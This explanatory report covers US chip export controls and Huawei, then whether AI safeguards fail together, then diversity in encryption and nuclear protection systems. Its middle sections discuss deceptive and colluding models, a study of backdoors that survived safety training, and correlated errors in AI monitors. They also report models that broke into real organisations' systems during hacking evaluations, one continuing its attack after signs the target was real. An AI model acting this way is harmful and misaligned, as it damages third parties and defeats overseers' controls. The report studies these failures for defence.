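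Chinese memory production is growing fast, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which limits how far Huawei will catch up. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte. That puts Nvidia nearly 200 times ahead if Huawei uses neither foreign memory nor slower substitutes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much HBM in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would put it about 100 times ahead. The memory gap would shrink by more than five-sixths, but the total gap only by half. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply it in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

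Within China, however, Huawei has become a large supplier of AI chips. Huawei's Eric Xu said this autumn that Ascend now outsells Nvidia there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, though he conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin* (2026) contradicts him, giving 678,000 chips for Nvidia and 572,000 for Huawei in the first half of 2026, but it does not name a source for these figures. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026)).

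### Making better chips with older machines

SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns with the previous generation of equipment by exposing the same layer several times. This is slower and costlier, and each extra step adds a chance of error. Epoch AI expects this limitation to keep SMIC at roughly the level of TSMC's 2020 technology until the end of the decade.

If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none is

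Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the die's area. Large dies therefore suffer much more than small ones. Suppose 70% of phone processors with an area of 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of dies of 800 square millimetres would. Huawei cut its dies from about 665 square millimetres to 400 when it designed the Ascend 950, which on this assumption would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. The actual yields are not public. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* relays a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with three at TSMC on similar technology.

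Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one layer of circuits on another, which it calls LogicFolding. *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports Huawei's claim that its first phone processor of this kind packs in 53.5% more transistors. Stacking large AI chips is much harder, because one bad layer ruins both. At the yields above, about half of stacked phone processors would work, but fewer than 2% of stacked 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing dies before joining them can avoid much of that loss, but heat and power are also harder to manage, and Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack its own circuits, which are denser, in about 2028.

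American export controls don't cover most of the machines for joining two layers. The machines they do cover matter more for adding a third. In the route-cost model, these controls have made the usual way of improving chips extremely expensive but left the next cheapest way partly open.

Huawei can also link more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends, and a system of 8,192 is due at the end of 2026. Analysts estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix did about 1.7 times as many calculations as Nvidia's rack of 72 chips while drawing about four times as much power. That is more than twice the electricity per calculation, a heavy cost for a company but tolerable for a state with plenty of power stations. In the larger system, distant chips share connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how badly this slows the system down.

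In September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next processor, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Running a model and training one

Chinese developers have found it much easier to run models on domestic chips than to train them. According to *Huawei AI Chips*, a guide by the consultancy ChoZan, DeepSeek runs its R1 and V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. The guide also lists iFlytek, SenseTime and China Mobile as using Ascends for training. But Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has continued to work with Huawei's hardware, and this autumn it released software tools to help other developers use it.

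DeepSeek is also the best-known example of the other substitute, training with less computing. According to its report on V3, the final run cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes staff, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. The model was trained on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules but which were banned under the 2023 rules. V3 is good evidence that a skilled team can do a great deal with a few thousand American chips, but it is little evidence of what the same team could do without them.

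How far efficiency can replace hardware depends on whether a state wants to reach a particular capability or catch up with a rival. Suppose a capability takes 100 units of computing today and the state has four. If better methods halve the requirement every year, the state gets there within five years without more chips. If it also doubles its computing every year, it gets there in less than two and a half. But a rival with 100 units can usually adopt the same methods once they are published, so better methods alone leave it 25 times ahead. Efficiency therefore defeats a control meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach for good, but does much less to weaken one meant to preserve a lead.

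Huawei's output, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, already looks large enough for a single big project, since Epoch AI says a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips. But Huawei's chips go to many companies, which mostly want them for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, written in 2025, named this scattering and the chips' defects as the main obstacles to large-scale training, and judged them serious but possible to overcome. A government that put one model above everything else could gather the chips in one place, but it would then have far fewer left for the experiments that precede a good training run and for putting the model to use.

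### What the gap between models measures

China's models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are. In comparisons of test scores at the start of 2026, the best Chinese models, most of which anyone can download, had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. That average excludes nearly all of this year's models. Huawei's processors trail Nvidia's by three to four years.

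The seven-month lag is not a reliable measure of how much the controls have slowed China, so its small size does not mean they have failed. Chinese developers trained many of their models on Nvidia chips that they had bought before the controls, bought legally under them, rented or smuggled, so the lag does not reflect the effect of going without those chips. They can also learn from American papers and from the answers of American models, which shortens the lag whatever chips they use. Some lag might exist even without the controls, because American companies spend more.

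Test scores also don't measure scale. Two countries may have equally good models while one can run a hundred times as many copies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the American government can't know how China is using its computing power unless data centres have to identify their customers. Without that information, and without a China that never faced controls to compare against, nobody can reliably estimate how many months the controls have set China back.

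### Buying time or building a rival

Supporters of the controls base their case mainly on quantity. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. This calculation works only if the increase is measured from 2025, when the Council assumes production of 800,000 chips. Epoch AI attributes much of the shortfall to the controls, because they restrict both the lithography machines Huawei needs to make better chips and the memory it needs to make more of them.

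Opponents reply that the controls created Huawei's market. Trump made this argument in November, saying that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) observes that the controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient methods Chinese developers now publish. The timing is weak evidence that the controls caused the faster production, since Beijing was already subsidising an independent chip industry before 2022.

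The H200 episode is better evidence. When Washington blocked a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025, Chinese officials began pushing companies towards domestic processors. Washington then offered the stronger H200, but Beijing restricted it. On paper, the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make this year. Beijing is leaving them in a warehouse during a shortage, so it evidently highly values not depending on the seller. Xu made the same point when he said that Chinese chips are slower but their supply is guaranteed.

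This supports the opponents' account of what the controls did, but it undercuts their remedy of selling China more chips. If Beijing will turn away American chips to protect Huawei, offering more of them won't make China dependent on them again. Sales also wouldn't do much to slow Huawei at present, because it already sells everything it can make. The controls help Huawei by giving it a secure future market, which justifies building factories, and customers with a strong reason to improve its software. Epoch AI thinks this could become self-reinforcing, though Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

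The limit on scale applies now and will probably last until about 2030. The independent industry matters most after that, when Washington may have little left to withhold. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the United States and its allies do before then, so it can't be judged from the chip figures alone.

### Checks inside the chip

Some proposals would put the control into the processor itself. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. If somebody has moved the chip from Singapore to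 Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a server in Singapore will wait at least 26 milliseconds for its reply. To fake a faster reply, a smuggler would have to extract the key and leave a copy in Singapore.

Other proposals would limit what a chip can do. A chip might stop working unless it regularly receives a new digital permit. It might also be unable to form fast connections with more than a set number of other chips, which would leave it useful for small jobs but not for training a large model.

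Location checks would mainly help against evasion. Investigators could have used them to trace a suspect company's chips, provided those chips already had the feature. The checks do nothing about substitution, because a Huawei processor will not carry an American check unless Beijing agrees to it. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, Nvidia supplied 34% of China's new AI chips in the first half of 2026. A limit built into every Nvidia chip would therefore have left up to two-thirds of the new chips unaffected in the country it mainly targets.

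Usage limits also make the chips that carry them worse, and each restriction gives honest customers a reason to consider a rival. The possibility that the US government could switch off a data centre is a strong reason to consider Huawei. A location check places very little burden on an honest owner, so it should drive away fewer buyers.

Both would also create a monoculture. If millions of chips accept permits signed with the same key, a thief who steals the key can unlock them all. An attacker or a faulty update could also shut them all down, as a CrowdStrike update did to many Windows computers. Giving each batch its own key would limit the damage, but the chips would still share a design.

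The features could still constrain many people for a few years. Nvidia's advantage in speed per chip is likely to grow from about 7 times to more than 17 by 2027, so smuggled Nvidia chips will remain worth having and tracing. Most buyers outside China can't get Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei supplies only a limited number of foreign customers. That will change if its factories ever catch up with Chinese demand. Controls on lithography machines affect more chips, because every advanced processor is made with these machines, whoever designed it. Those controls will hold until China can build its own machines, which Epoch AI doesn't expect before 2030.

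## Do the safeguards on AI systems fail together?

Once a developer has the chips to train a powerful model, much of the protection against misuse and accidents depends on what the developer does next. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, filter what goes in and comes out, monitor use, and have outsiders test models before release. The leading companies don't claim that any one of these is enough. After its models broke into real organisations' computers during tests, Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the incidents "demonstrate the importance of defense-in-depth approaches". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle of its safety work, and that Google DeepMind invokes it as a way to protect against misuse.

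People still find ways round the safeguards on released models, so it matters whether those safeguards tend to fail separately or together.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai studied alignment techniques, which are ways of building or training a model so that it behaves as people intend. They chose seven:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.
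- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written rules.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- Debate: two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the activity inside a model that goes with, say, dishonesty, and alter it.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one.
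- Scientist AI: a proposed system would explain and predict but not pursue goals.

They then asked whether each technique could fail under seven conditions. Developers might find it too burdensome to use. AI abilities might become extreme or jump suddenly. A model might learn early in training to feign good behaviour, or several models might collude. Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model misbehave much more widely. Checking an answer might be nearly as hard as producing it. Finally, good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations.

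| Could it fail because of... | Cost | Leap in ability | Early deception | Collusion | Spreading misbehaviour | Difficulty of checking | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
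| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |

The three cheapest training methods share five weaknesses, and two of the methods have exactly the same six. Dung and Mai trace this overlap to the standard way of making a model. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text and then adjust its behaviour, and all three methods belong to the second stage. A company that uses all three therefore gets much less protection than three independent safeguards would give.

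Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. According to the table, both could fail only in a new situation where the model's training doesn't carry over. But Dung and Mai knew of no leading model that had been trained by debate, and they leave open whether debate works in practice.

In theory, Scientist AI and representation engineering are an even better combination, since no condition clearly defeats both. But Scientist AI's one clear weakness is its cost, and if a company decides not to pay for it, the only layer left is representation engineering, with both of its weaknesses. Developers also might not be able to combine Scientist AI with the standard way of making a model.

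Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They ran no experiments and relied on argument and other people's research. A "yes" in their table does not indicate how likely the failure is. Two techniques with a "yes" in the same column may also fail at different points, since human raters might be unable to keep up with a leap in ability that an AI rater could still handle. The table and the text also disagree in places. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both.

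Some experimental evidence supports the worry that safeguards can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard kinds of safety training, used together, failed to remove a hidden bad behaviour triggered by a particular cue. The methods did fail jointly, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves.

The analysis also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and legal controls, which Dung and Mai consider promising because they work differently from training. So the table is a good reason to doubt that several kinds of training amount to several layers of defence, but we can infer little from it about a company's safeguards as a whole.

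### How alike are the models?

Some of the safeguards outside training use one AI model to check another's work. This does little good if both models make the same mistakes, and programs written by rival companies' models often contained the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Agreement was above chance for 97.5% of pairs in the first set and for every pair in the second.

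Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, which weakens the hope that better models will make better checkers. By contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found in their study of code that stronger models had less in common with the rest. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same tests, whereas Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers. But together they make it unsafe to assume a trend in either direction.

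Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models. The graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake.

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong. Its grader, answering the same questions, would get 20 wrong, including 15 that the model also missed, and on 9 of those 15 both give the same wrong answer. The grader therefore approves 9 wrong answers and rejects the 5 correct ones that it would have missed itself, so it scores the model at 74% when the true score is 70%. If the two had given the same wrong answer only as often as expected by chance, on 5 of the 15, the grader's errors would have cancelled out and the score would have been correct. For a safeguard, the 9 approved mistakes matter more than the score because they are failures that the check didn't catch.

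Nobody looking only at the grader's output would notice a shared failure. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) points out that such a failure can look exactly like successful confirmation, because every checker agrees and none raises an alarm.

### Forecasts by three companies' models

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used forecasts instead of exam questions. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model gave a probability of yes, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion. Gemini's correlations with the other two were 0.75 and 0.74. Spiro concludes that asking all three models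 is only slightly more informative than asking one.

The models were newer than many of the events, so some of the answers may have been in their training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Removing these questions only changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test would miss a question whose answer was in the training data of only one or two of the models.

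A larger problem is that the measure produces high correlations even between forecasters who have no influence on each other. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and toss separate coins, answering 40% for heads and 60% for tails. If half the questions resolve as yes, their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because both forecasts are far too low whenever the answer is yes and far too high whenever it is no. Some of Spiro's 0.77 therefore reflects how hard the questions were, and his figures don't show how much. He compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research, but the comparison is useful only if those researchers measured errors in the same way.

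Spiro also compared the models' biases with those of human forecasters across five topics. Before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the human biases closely matched the pattern he later found in the models, which suggests that the models picked up their biases from human writing. Five topics are too few to establish this, but if it is true, human reviewers would share some of the models' biases and so be a less independent check on them.

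### Alike compared with what?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a general objection to measurements like these. To say that models agree too much, a researcher has to decide how much agreement to expect from independent models, and different reasonable choices give very different answers. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so this is not a dispute between rival groups.

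The usual baseline takes account only of how accurate each model is. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. On the 50 easy ones, each is right with probability 0.9, and on the 50 hard ones with probability 0.3, so each scores 60% overall. An analyst who knows only the scores would expect both to be wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16 questions. They will in fact both be wrong on about

50 × 0.1² + 50 × 0.7² = 25

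The analyst would see nine extra joint failures and might attribute them to shared training, even though the only cause is that some questions are harder than others.

Difficulty can also explain why models choose the same wrong answer. If 80% of wrong answers to a question go to one tempting option and 10% go to each of two others, two models that are wrong independently will agree 66% of the time. That is above the 60% that Kim and colleagues found.

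Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two collections of questions with slightly different sets of models. They estimated how difficult each answer option was, counting tempting wrong options as hard. Much of the apparent similarity between the models then disappeared, and the correlation for some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows why this does not settle the matter. They had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, the models did not seem unusually alike, because any question they all missed looked hard. When they added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible. The same thing happened with 40 versions of a standard statistical method for predicting people's incomes. A complete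 monoculture could therefore escape detection, because there would be nothing to compare it with.

They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement between models while treating them as independent. A researcher therefore has to justify the baseline on grounds other than its ability to explain the agreement, and check whether the conclusion holds under another reasonable baseline.

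For the first collection, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to work. In the second, which has 451 models from a wider range of developers, they found some monoculture. The models fell into two groups, which corresponded more closely to who had built them than to their accuracy or skill in particular subjects.

The choice of baseline does not change the number of joint failures. In the example, both models are wrong on 25 questions whatever the reason, and a defender who relied on one to catch the other's mistakes would miss all 25. The reason matters when the defender decides whether to add a third model. A model with a different training history may catch many of the 25 if the first two share a quirk of training, but it will probably miss most of them if the questions are hard for every model.

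Good evidence shows that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, but the evidence on how many of those mistakes come from shared ancestry is much weaker. These studies also tested models that are now well behind the best, using exam questions and forecasts. None measured how often a monitoring model overlooks a dangerous action that another model also fails to recognise as dangerous, which is what a developer most needs to know.

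### Can training make models err differently?

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether a developer with only one dataset can train several models that rarely all fail on the same case. Their results are mathematical proofs about programs that sort cases into two classes, such as "approve" and "reject".

Whether the safeguards fail together depends on why the models fail. Training usually involves random choices, and sometimes a model gets a case wrong because of bad luck in those choices. Retraining it with new random choices may then correct the mistake, and the chance that every copy gets the case wrong can drop very quickly as the number of copies grows.

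Cohen and colleagues proved this for methods whose answers depend mainly on the random choices and very little on which sample of data they happened to receive. Let q be the chance that one trained model gets a particular case wrong. Let ρ (rho) be the chance that two samples of data lead to different answers on that case when the random choices are the same. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples, the chance that all k copies are wrong is no more than

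(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, three copies trained on the same data would all be wrong at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of samples. That is much lower than 5%, but fully independent models would all be wrong only about 0.01% of the time.

Retraining on the same data cannot supply information that the data lack. Suppose one case in a thousand belongs to an unusual type, and a developer collects a thousand cases at random. The data have a 37% chance of containing no example of that type. Every model trained on them may then get such cases wrong, and training a hundred models would not help. To bring the chance of having no example below 1%, the developer needs about 4,600 cases. Cohen and colleagues proved that some increase of this kind in the amount of data is unavoidable in the worst case.

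They also found that training each model on separate data is usually more efficient than using the special methods that make retraining work, unless a developer needs the stability for some other reason.

The proofs don't cover language models, which Cohen and colleagues leave to future work. But language-model developers all draw on much of the same public text, so their models are likely to share its gaps. Several copies of a safety filter, trained with different random choices, might correct each other's chance errors, but they would be a poor defence against a kind of attack absent from their training data.

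### One tester for four developers

Developers can also use the same outside testers. Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees, tests how well new models can hack. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular was the common factor in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models broke into real organisations' systems.

OpenAI had prompted the search for such cases on 21 July 2026, when it disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test and had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had reached the internet and attacked three real organisations. All six involved Irregular's test environment, where somebody had left the internet connection open, so the models did not need to break out.

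Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. OpenAI, quoted on Willison's software blog (2026), blamed a misconfiguration of Irregular's environment and said its model attacked a real website because the site shared its name with the fictional company the model had to attack. Meta also spoke of a "misconfiguration" by the tester and said it was still investigating, according to a BBC report relayed by Attack of the Fanboy in *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*. Google was the last to disclose a case. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told all four developers in late July.

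The number of separate failures is harder to establish. In August an Irregular spokesperson called the first three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario. That fits the case of the fictional company with a real namesake, which Anthropic's models had also attacked, but not Anthropic's other two incidents, which Anthropic says arose in different scenarios. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. In the other, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

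The Record noted that Irregular never gave a total, and quoted a computer scientist who found "a lot of marketing spin" in its account. But the accounts agree that the tests had internet access when people thought they had none. That is enough to call it a common-cause failure across four rival developers, even if counting the results as "one issue" is generous.

The layers within each test were not independent either, because the same false belief, that the test was offline, weakened both the human checks and the models' own restraint. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that it applies to released models to measure what the models could do without them, which left isolation as the main barrier. Careful checks of the connections or live monitoring of the logs could have caught the mistake, but neither company knew that the tests were online. The models' safety training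 should have been another barrier, but the models had been told that they had no internet access, so they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

The models did differ once there were signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was not. An unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into these differences because the models were doing different tasks.

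Reading samples of the logs would have been a weak safeguard, because only six of the 141,006 runs contained incidents. Someone who read a thousand transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. The earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

Using four testers instead of one would have limited how far this mistake spread, but there would have been four environments to secure. OpenAI's statement covered a second incident, during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, so other testers have accidents too. Sharing a tester also helped once the fault was found. Anthropic says it told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular was able to check its work for other clients and disable the faulty test for everyone.

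If a shared tester's tests missed a dangerous ability, four developers might all wrongly conclude that their models lacked it, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Nothing in these incidents suggests that Irregular's measurements were wrong, but an error of that kind would be harder to notice than a hacked website.

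## How is useful diversity built, and what does it cost?

Defenders in encryption and nuclear power have tried to build backups that fail separately, and the drawbacks of doing so are documented in both fields.

### A second kind of mathematics

When a browser connects to a website, the two computers must agree on a secret key while anyone on the network can listen. Most browsers and websites have done this with X25519, a method that a large enough quantum computer could break. No such machine exists yet, but a spy can record traffic now and decrypt it later. NIST therefore began a public competition for replacements in 2016, and in August 2024 it published a standard for the winner, ML-KEM.

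ML-KEM relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. Roughly speaking, an attacker has to find the grid point nearest to a given position. This is easy on squared paper but appears to be extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions, even for a quantum computer. Nobody has proved this, so confidence comes from many years of failed attacks.

In March 2025 NIST (2025) chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM. Unlike ML-KEM, HQC relies on error-correcting codes, which disc players use to recover data from scratched discs. HQC hides a message under so many deliberate errors that only the holder of a secret key can remove enough of them for the code to repair the rest. NIST still recommends ML-KEM for general use and wants HQC available in case somebody finds a weakness in ML-KEM.

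The fate of another candidate, SIKE, shows why a spare seemed worth having. It used a third kind of mathematics, involving maps between elliptic curves. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept it in the competition as one of four possible companions to ML-KEM. Before the end of the month, Castryck and Decru broke it without a quantum computer in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022). Their revised program recovers a key for the smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

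Larger keys gave SIKE little extra protection. Sutherland (2022) reported in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the first program broke the three larger versions in about 2, 8 and 20 hours. SIKE was not a hasty invention either, since Castryck and Decru dated its underlying scheme to 2011 in a 2023 talk with the same title.

But SIKE was a candidate for the backup, not the main standard. Fewer people may have tried to break a backup that relies on different mathematics. This seems to have influenced NIST's final choice between HQC and BIKE, both based on error-correcting codes. According to Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025), in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, HQC's replies are about three times as large as BIKE's. NIST still preferred HQC because estimates of how often its decryption fails had stayed stable. Such failures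 can reveal the secret key, and earlier errors in BIKE's estimates had left it open to attack.

### A spare, a pair or a mixture

Defenders with two methods can use one and keep the other as a spare, use both on every message so that an attacker has to break both, or let different users choose different methods.

| What goes wrong | Spare kept ready | Both used together | Different users, different methods |
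|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a break of one method | Protects messages sent after the switch | Protects all messages | Protects users of the other method |
| A state breaks one method secretly | No protection, because nobody knows to switch | Protects all messages | Protects users of the other method |
| A programmer makes a mistake in one method | Protects messages sent after the switch | Usually protects all messages | Protects users of the other method |
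| One discovery breaks both methods | No protection | No protection | No protection |

For secrets, using both methods together is the strongest arrangement. Switching to a spare method cannot protect a message that somebody has already recorded, and if different users rely on different methods, some are exposed whichever method fails.

In 2019 Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, tried SIKE on live connections for 53 days. Kwiatkowski and Valenta explain in *The TLS Post-Quantum Experiment* that every connection also used X25519 as a fallback. When SIKE failed three years later, anyone who had recorded those connections still had to break X25519 to read them.

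Browsers now usually pair X25519 with ML-KEM. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) gives two reasons for keeping X25519. Somebody might break ML-KEM before quantum computers arrive, and, more importantly in Cloudflare's view, programmers make mistakes. A timing flaw called KyberSlash affected many programs that used an earlier version of ML-KEM, including Cloudflare's own, though it did not affect the way web connections used it.

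This pair would no longer protect traffic recorded today if somebody broke ML-KEM and somebody also built a large quantum computer. Pairing ML-KEM with HQC would cover that case, provided the two fail independently.

### The price in bytes and the state of adoption

The newer methods require the two computers to exchange more data to agree on a key. These are the sizes in bytes for the smallest version of each method.

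| Method | First message | Reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| ML-KEM | 800 | 768 | 1,568 |
| HQC | 2,249 | 4,497 | 6,746 |
| Classic McEliece | 261,120 | 96 | 261,216 |

A network packet holds about 1,400 bytes, so ML-KEM's two messages need two packets and HQC's need six. If a network loses one packet in a hundred at random, about 2% of exchanges with ML-KEM will lose at least one packet, compared with about 6% for HQC. Calculation is a smaller problem, because the smallest version of HQC needs about 660,000 processor cycles in all, or a fifth of a millisecond on a typical computer, based on the speeds that Alagic and colleagues list.

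Classic McEliece, which also uses codes, has an enormous key but a tiny reply, so it could suit a private network that sends the key once and uses it many times. NIST left it out partly because few people had asked for it and each additional standard complicates the change. NIST may reconsider once ISO, the international standards body, finishes its own work on the method.

HQC is not yet ready to use as a standard. NIST had planned to publish a draft about a year after the announcement and a final version in 2027. At the beginning of December 2026, its news page, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, still listed no draft. The draft must go through a 90-day comment period, so a final version in 2027 is still possible, but the schedule now looks tight.

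ML-KEM, by contrast, has spread quickly. More than half of human traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption by October 2025, and Cloudflare (2026) put the share at over 65% in April 2026. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which compiles Cloudflare's data, reports that 57% of all requests, including those from bots, used it between July and September, up from 32% a year earlier. But only 3.7% of Cloudflare's customers' own servers supported ML-KEM for connections with Cloudflare in October 2025.

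So far the change has mostly replaced one monoculture with another. The old method still runs beside ML-KEM, but only ML-KEM protects the traffic against a quantum computer.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, already have more variety. One of the two signature standards from 2024 uses lattices, and the other relies only on hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. The hash-based standard is the more cautious choice, but its signatures are longer. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2026) reports that NIST's testing programme had validated 81 implementations of the lattice standard and 33 of the hash-based one by March 2026. NIST is still evaluating nine more signature schemes.

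### Shutting down a reactor in two ways

A nuclear power station's protection system monitors measurements such as pressure and temperature and shuts the reactor down if they pass a limit. It usually has several identical channels, so that one broken sensor can't prevent a shutdown or cause one. As in the beta-factor model, extra channels of the same kind do little against a fault they all share.

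On 25 February 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey received an automatic signal to shut down, but both breakers that should have released its control rods stayed closed. Operators shut it down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators found that the same failure had gone unnoticed three days earlier because an operator had pressed the manual control at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

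Both breakers relied on the same kind of device, which should have opened them when it lost voltage. Poor maintenance had left these devices prone to sticking. The manual control also powered a second device that worked the opposite way, opening the breaker when it received current. The NRC later required plants with this arrangement to connect the automatic signal to both devices. In 1984 it also adopted a rule requiring plants to have equipment that differed from the normal shutdown system and would limit the harm if that system failed.

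Digital protection systems made the problem harder, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Identical channels that receive similar measurements may therefore all fail when the reactor needs them. In 1993 the NRC adopted a policy requiring applicants to assume a shared software failure during each accident covered by the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, they had to provide a backup that performed either the same function or a different one that would keep the plant safe. They also had to explain why the same fault was unlikely to affect both the original system and the backup. The backup could be ordinary equipment of good quality, or an operator's action if there was time for it.

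A 1994 guide written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists six kinds of difference: design, equipment, function, signal, software and people. A backup shutdown system may use relays instead of a computer, or inject a neutron-absorbing liquid instead of inserting control rods. Separate teams may write and test its software.

Some kinds of diversity protect better than others. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and still made many of the same mistakes, so using separate programmers offers weaker protection than adding a backup with no software. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear station opened in 1995 with a computer-based protection system and a backup that used magnetic logic instead of software. But even a backup without software will fail along with the computer if both follow a specification with the wrong temperature limit.

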